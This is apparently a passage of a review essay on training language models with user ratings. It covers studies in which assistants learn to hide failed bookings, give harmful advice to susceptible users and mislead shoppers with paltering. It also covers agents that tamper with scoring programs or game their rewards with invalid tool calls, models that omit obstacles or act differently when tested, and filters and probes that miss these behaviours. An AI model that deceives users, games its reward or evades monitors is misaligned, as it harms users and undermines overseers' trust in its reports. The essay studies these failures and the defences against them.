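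Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version of it was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from learning to claim false success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

To see why, suppose users rate a false confirmation 9 out of 10, a remark raising doubt about the weather 6, and an honest error message 3. With no filter, training favours the false confirmation. If a filter removes every false confirmation but misses the remark about the weather, that remark becomes the highest-rated reply left. The honest message still ranks last, because the filter does not change how users rate it.

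The filter had access to the tool calls, and its instructions for this setting specified that users could not see them and that hiding an error counted as deception. Even so, many of the conversations it approved in the booking and risky-advice settings contained problematic behaviour. Talking someone out of a trip is sometimes good advice, so a judge reading one conversation may have no clear reason to object. The same remark would be much more suspicious if it followed hundreds of failed bookings.

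The therapy and political results are harder to explain, because the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, and the ones it approved were much less harmful than the model's typical output. Yet the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. If the more encouraging of two acceptable replies keeps getting the thumbs up, the model can learn to be more encouraging in general, and its replies can go further than any the filter approved.

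Penalising vetoed conversations, as Li and colleagues' later method does, ought to work better than discarding them, but these judges missed the subtle cases.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

Developers usually test a model before releasing it, so Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models. Two measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answers to quiz questions or its feedback on a piece of work when the user expressed an opinion. The third measured how often a model produced toxic text when completing 400 unfinished sentences.

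The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Models also trained on safety data scored better, but the therapy chatbot was still harmful, so a developer who relied on the scores could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked.

Narrow learning is only part of the explanation. Each starting prompt appeared only once in training, and the models behaved harmfully on topics that training had left out. Some of the behaviour also carried over between settings. The model trained to give advice about risky actions consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it as a booking assistant. The public tests did not reveal this behaviour because they didn't include a user with a harmful wish or a tool that fails out of sight. Prompts like those in training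 would reveal more, but usually only the developer has them.

Looking inside the model may not solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Anthropic researchers had used a similar probe to separate good from bad behaviour almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the model trained by RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model needs some internal signal to insert flaws on cue, but a model that has learned to write tangled programs may not represent which of them are wrong.

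### Reasoning that defends what training rewarded

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before it replied. Training had not included any written reasoning, so they could see whether reasoning would stop the model from giving harmful advice, and it almost never did.

In one comparison, two versions of a user differed only in how the notes described him. In both, he was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine, was exhausted, and asked whether to take a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot concluded in its scratchpad that the drug was the only way for him to keep his job, and urged him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine his addiction, it listed the dangers of relapse in its scratchpad and wrote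 that it would suggest other ways to cope.

In its scratchpads, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading his situation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. When they asked the model directly whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it answered no. The general principle survived training but did not affect the model's advice to susceptible users.

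This is weak evidence of what caused the replies, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer. The prompt was also extreme, repeatedly telling the model to question its own motives, because milder prompts had produced only vague reasoning. Whether or not the reasoning is faithful, a monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would find few here, since most of the text expresses concern for the user. When the booking assistant reasoned first, it stopped inventing booking details but still did not mention the error.

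### How much depends on the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues repeated the training on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour again increased significantly, although they tuned the training settings less. An alternative method that trained the model only on the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly.

A stronger objection is that simulated users gave all the ratings. The researchers wrote the prompts that made these users reward bad behaviour, so the models' learning it is partly a result of the setup. They reply that only a small minority of real users would have to rate this way, because the models learned to target such users even when they were only 2% of the total. In the booking setting, users need no special weakness, since none of them can see the failed tool call. Testing harmful advice on real people would also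 be expensive and probably unethical.

The argument about bookings is the most convincing part of this reply, because it depends on what users can see, not on their character. The argument from the 2% result is weaker, because the result shows only that a small group can be enough when those users reliably reward encouragement and the simulation rates every reply. Real ratings are much scarcer, as Meta's hearts were, and real users are less consistent.

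Williams and colleagues also cited Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence from real people, but Carroll's later criticism of it weakens that evidence. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattering advice now provide better human evidence. They show that real people's ratings can reward bad advice, but they don't show that training on those ratings would produce a chatbot as extreme as this one.

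Other features of the simulation probably made the problem worse than it would be in a real service. The booking tool failed every time, so the assistant was never rewarded for making a booking. In three of the four settings, the same Llama model played both the user and the assistant, so the assistant may have learned to exploit the quirks of a language model as well as weaknesses that people share. On the other hand, the study trained on conversations with only one or two replies from the assistant. Training with up to ten replies was too unstable to increase the harm further, so the results don't show what an assistant trained with a better method might learn to do over weeks of contact with one person.

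Williams and colleagues also say that the best-known real cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This training may have contributed, but the platforms offer companionship, so they may also attract more vulnerable users. The study is good evidence that models will learn to exploit this kind of weakness in ratings when it is present, but it can't show how often real ratings contain it.

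### Obstacles that current models leave out

Recent tests of commercial models look for a similar failure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, had already included a related test with a broken search tool.

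A missing file resembles the failed booking tool, but the increase does not prove that training on approval was responsible. Rewards for finishing tasks could have the same effect if the grader checks only the final product. Shorter answers could also explain the increase, because the new models use fewer tokens than their predecessors, and a model that has learned to be brief may drop the sentence about the missing file along with other details. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing versions of the model trained with different rewards.

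Inability is a less likely cause of the omissions. OpenAI substantially reduced them by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, so the models can often report an obstacle when told to. Such instructions are useful and easy to add, but the trained tendency remains wherever a developer leaves them out.

The same model did better in other tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which agents had chances to cheat at their tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring program. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because an agent can do its work without cheating and still write a report that omits what went wrong.

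Both sets of results also depend on the model behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, the omission rate outside tests could be higher than OpenAI measured.

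## Asking for feedback once the outcome is known

A developer can reveal or simulate the outcome before asking people for a rating, instead of collecting ratings too early and then trying to repair them by filtering or by correcting for raters' beliefs. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

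Liang and colleagues use "utility" for the value to the user of everything that follows the conversation, such as the traveller's booking and her trip. Somebody has to predict it, and the prediction can rest on either of two sets of beliefs:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × V(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × V(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "the room is refundable", and V(s) is the utility she can expect in that state, given what she will now do. The probability b(s) is the one she assigns to s after the conversation, and w(s) comes from a separate model of the world, the simulator.

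Immediate feedback reflects the foresight value. The assistant can raise it by helping her choose better, but also by making her more optimistic about a bad choice. Suppose a refundable room is worth 1 to her, a non-refundable one −1 and no booking 0, and the only room available is non-refundable. If the assistant says the room is refundable and she is 90% sure it is, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the assistant told the truth, she would book nothing, which is worth 0, so lying gets better feedback.

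Suppose the simulator is only 80% sure that the room is non-refundable. The hindsight value of the lie is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the truth earns more. A more persuasive lie could make her 99% sure and raise the foresight value to 0.98, but the hindsight value would stay at −0.6. So even an inaccurate simulator removes the reward for raising false hopes.

The argument holds only if the simulator's beliefs are independent of what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues propose leaving the conversation out of the prompt when the simulator is a language model. A simulator given the assistant's message might also believe that the room was refundable, and the assistant would again be rewarded for the lie.

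An independent simulator can still lead to bad advice. If it wrongly gave the room a 60% chance of being refundable, booking would look worth 0.2, and the assistant would get more reward by persuading her to book. The assistant could steer users towards whatever the simulator overrates, even though it could not cause the simulator's mistake.

The simulation must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

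γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If a step is a day and daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with γ = 0.9, three weeks of hindsight lowers this limit from 9 to about 1. With γ = 0.99 it falls only from 99 to 80. For someone who cares about next year almost as much as tomorrow, three weeks of hindsight guarantees little.

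### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop. A customer chooses among three products, looking for, for example, the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant has a list of each product's features, some marked as unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask the assistant about everything else.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulated both the customer and the outcomes. The simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy in each, and chose the shop that had served it better. It made this choice straight after the conversations for immediate feedback, or after being given some information about the result for hindsight feedback, such as whether the television met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

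They measured true utility separately. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when $1,438 would have been enough scores 0.77. The results for a Llama assistant with 7 billion parameters, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

| Algorithm | Feedback | Simulator | Satisfaction | True utility |
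|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 70-billion model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight | The assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 70-billion model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. In one conversation, an assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its list did not give that television's resolution. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model, which did have 8K.

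The third row supports the argument about inaccurate simulators. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, yet training with it still produced positive utility. Hindsight lowered satisfaction from about 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale.

The researchers also built simulated restaurant and course-advice services. In both, training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction while true utility fell. Training with hindsight raised true utility. Some of the gain in honesty carried over to other tasks. On a set of public tests for invented content, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback in the shop and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The effect on a sycophancy test was much smaller.

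### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shop, half with a model trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on hindsight. After deciding what to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who chose to return it.

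| Measure | Immediate-feedback model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The difference in immediate ratings could easily be due to chance. A developer who compared the two models by asking users to rate them at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to choose the honest one. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

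The study was artificial, and the median session took about five minutes. Participants shopped for an assigned requirement. They chose from a few set questions and received replies generated in advance, so they could not press the assistant on a doubtful answer. The outcome was also easy to check. Buyers later learned a fact that the assistant already had or that its list left blank, so a program could have caught the false claims by comparing the reply with the list, without simulating anything. The study therefore gives good evidence that people judge advice differently once they know the facts, but little evidence that a simulator can predict how a new job will turn out.

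People who bought nothing received no further information, so if an assistant had talked someone out of a good purchase, neither rating would have shown it. Ratings given in hindsight could also fail to penalize the booking assistant that learned to discourage trips, unless the simulator showed users what would have happened if they had gone.

AI judges, not people, gave the feedback used in training. In a separate check, the AI preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios from one simple task can't show that AI judges and people would agree on harder questions.

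### When claims stop depending on the facts

The same group looked more closely at what immediate feedback had done to its models. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, applied the term to language models. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters told the customer that the product had the feature:

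| What the assistant's list showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so before training, a "yes" was correct about 73% of the time. After training, it was correct only 39% of the time, little better than the one-in-three chance that any given product had the feature.

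The researchers also checked whether the model had lost track of the facts. They gave it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it assigned to "true" as its belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means that the model's claims match its beliefs exactly or, like a consistent liar's, reverse them exactly. An index near 1 means that its claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. That would fit the theory of hidden outcomes.

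Some of the misleading replies used only true statements, a practice called paltering. An example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. According to an AI judge, paltering became 57.8% more common in the shop after training. It was also associated with a larger drop in the buyer's utility, 0.89 after training compared with 0.49 before. A filter that checks only for false statements would miss these replies.

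The figures for paltering are less certain than those for false claims. People who labelled the same replies agreed only slightly more often than chance, although the AI judge matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time. The models also came from the group's own experiments with simulated customers. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four types of misleading language measured rose by only about 8% to 10%. The results show what training on immediate satisfaction can do in a setting that rewards a sale, but they don't show how often commercial assistants mislead people.

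### Asking users again later

Instead of relying on the simulation, a developer can ask real users again after they have acted, which is one way to keep OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects this later feedback. It prompts users for ratings after a conversation about a subject such as travel or shopping, and again when an email arrives that shares enough words with the conversation. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair.

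Participants changed their rating of trust in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it in 32. One person had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after correcting for five tests. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, so the study provides little evidence about slower or more serious consequences.

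The method needs access to users' email and browsing history. The extension kept the history on the user's computer and asked permission before sharing each relevant period, but three of the eight participants wanted finer control. It is also unclear why users changed their ratings. A related email does not show that the user followed the advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues could not separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it had been obvious all along.

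A larger trial shows why later ratings need a comparison group. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Without the control group, a developer might have credited the advice with any improvement caused by time or a pleasant chat.

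Such trials are slow and easily disrupted. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week test of a nutrition chatbot in which participants logged their meals daily and filled in a questionnaire weekly. Partway through, the chatbot temporarily lost access to the meal data. A developer may also replace the model several times before a trial like this ends.

A policy could also exploit the timing of the survey. If developers always surveyed users after three weeks, training would favour advice that helps within three weeks, even if it does harm later. Varying the timing would make it harder to exploit.

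Some users never discover that anything went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* compared thumbs-up rates across more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. The rate was higher than average in conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. The researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, which partly explains the low rate. But when users had adopted a false belief, the rate stayed above average. These users are the more important warning, because they would probably give another thumbs up if asked again.

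### Returns, retention and work that lasts

Users' later behavior can replace a survey. Returning a product takes effort, so a return is harder to dismiss as a passing mood, and shops already record returns. However, there is little direct evidence that this works. In the 200-person study, the choice to keep or return the product clearly separated the two models, but participants didn't have to send anything back. Real customers also return things because they are damaged or the wrong size, and keep bad purchases because returning them is a nuisance. An assistant rewarded for few returns could recommend products that customers can't send back, just as a travel assistant rewarded for few cancellations could book non-refundable rooms.

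Retention, meaning whether users come back, is easier to measure but a worse sign of benefit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice over about a year, starting with 1,182 people. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. The study did not assign people to use the service, and it measured time spent with others only in the second survey, so loneliness may have come first. Either way, these users kept returning without being better off. A policy trained on retention could raise its reward by making people depend on it. Single-session ratings already tend to favour comfort over long-term benefit, and *Position* (2026) argues that companies' product incentives already reinforce this tendency.

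Programming offers a more useful delayed signal, because programmers either keep code or change it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, first trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or rejected each suggestion. For its coding agent, Composer, the company also looks at what happens afterwards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

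Composer learned two ways to game the reward. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and adjusted the reward. Meta's classifier, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions.

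Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, because people trying to get work done notice when it fails. That holds for a missing edit, but not for a security flaw that stays in the code unnoticed. Most of the feedback arrived within an hour, so it mainly reflects what a programmer notices quickly.

### Showing users what the assistant did

When the hidden outcome is something the assistant has already done, the developer can show users the log of its actions without waiting. If the traveller saw the hotel site's error message, she would no longer approve of a false "done".

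In practice, people read logs badly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of a computer-using agent. With an ordinary log, participants missed small errors that had large effects. They found errors faster with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also became more confident, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. Such users could therefore give ratings more confidently without making them more informative. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they checked agents' work by sampling parts of it and using rules of thumb.

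A better display can help with simpler questions. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. Their accuracy was 80% with an existing display and 93% with a new one. These participants knew what to look for, whereas a user checking a booking has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

Logs also take users time to read, and agents can learn to manipulate them, as in the software-installation examples. A monitor could be more selective and pick out the few decisions that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention, and point to evidence that the user can check.

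Whether the outcome is real or simulated, that evidence has to come from a source the assistant does not control. Lang and colleagues mention a case that their theory leaves out, in which an assistant manages someone's investments and also reports how they are doing. If it reports false gains, its client will be just as misled a year later.

### Full access for a sample of cases

A developer can also give a rater everything, including the tool calls, the files and the final state of the websites, but only for some cases. Recent systems use AI for this. The evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) runs after a computer-using agent has finished, and it can open the saved files and inspect the original workspace. If the task was to export a document as a PDF, it checks that the PDF exists and compares its contents with the source. The developers use its reports to select examples for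 training.

This is much stronger evidence than the agent's own message, but the evaluator can still make mistakes. *AgentHorizon* (2026) explains that existing tests need a separate checking script for each task, and that a script may not recognise every acceptable result. AI judges are a cheaper substitute for expert reviewers, but they may overlook a wrong input or an action the user never requested. An agent trained against such a judge will tend to learn which errors the judge misses.

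Privacy is the main drawback when the cases come from real users. Checking the traveller's booking might mean opening her email and her hotel account, so the developer would need her consent, and the people who agree may not be typical of all users.

Checking only a sample also weakens the deterrent. In the earlier booking example, if inspectors examined only one booking in 20, the penalty for hiding a failure would have to exceed 34 instead of 1.7, even if they missed nothing in the bookings they examined. The developer could avoid such large penalties by training only on the inspected cases, but would then have far less data. Either way, the assistant must not be able to tell which cases the inspectors will choose. A simple way to ensure this is to draw the sample after the work is finished. If the developer draws it after the trip, the inspectors can also ask the hotel whether the traveller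 got her room.
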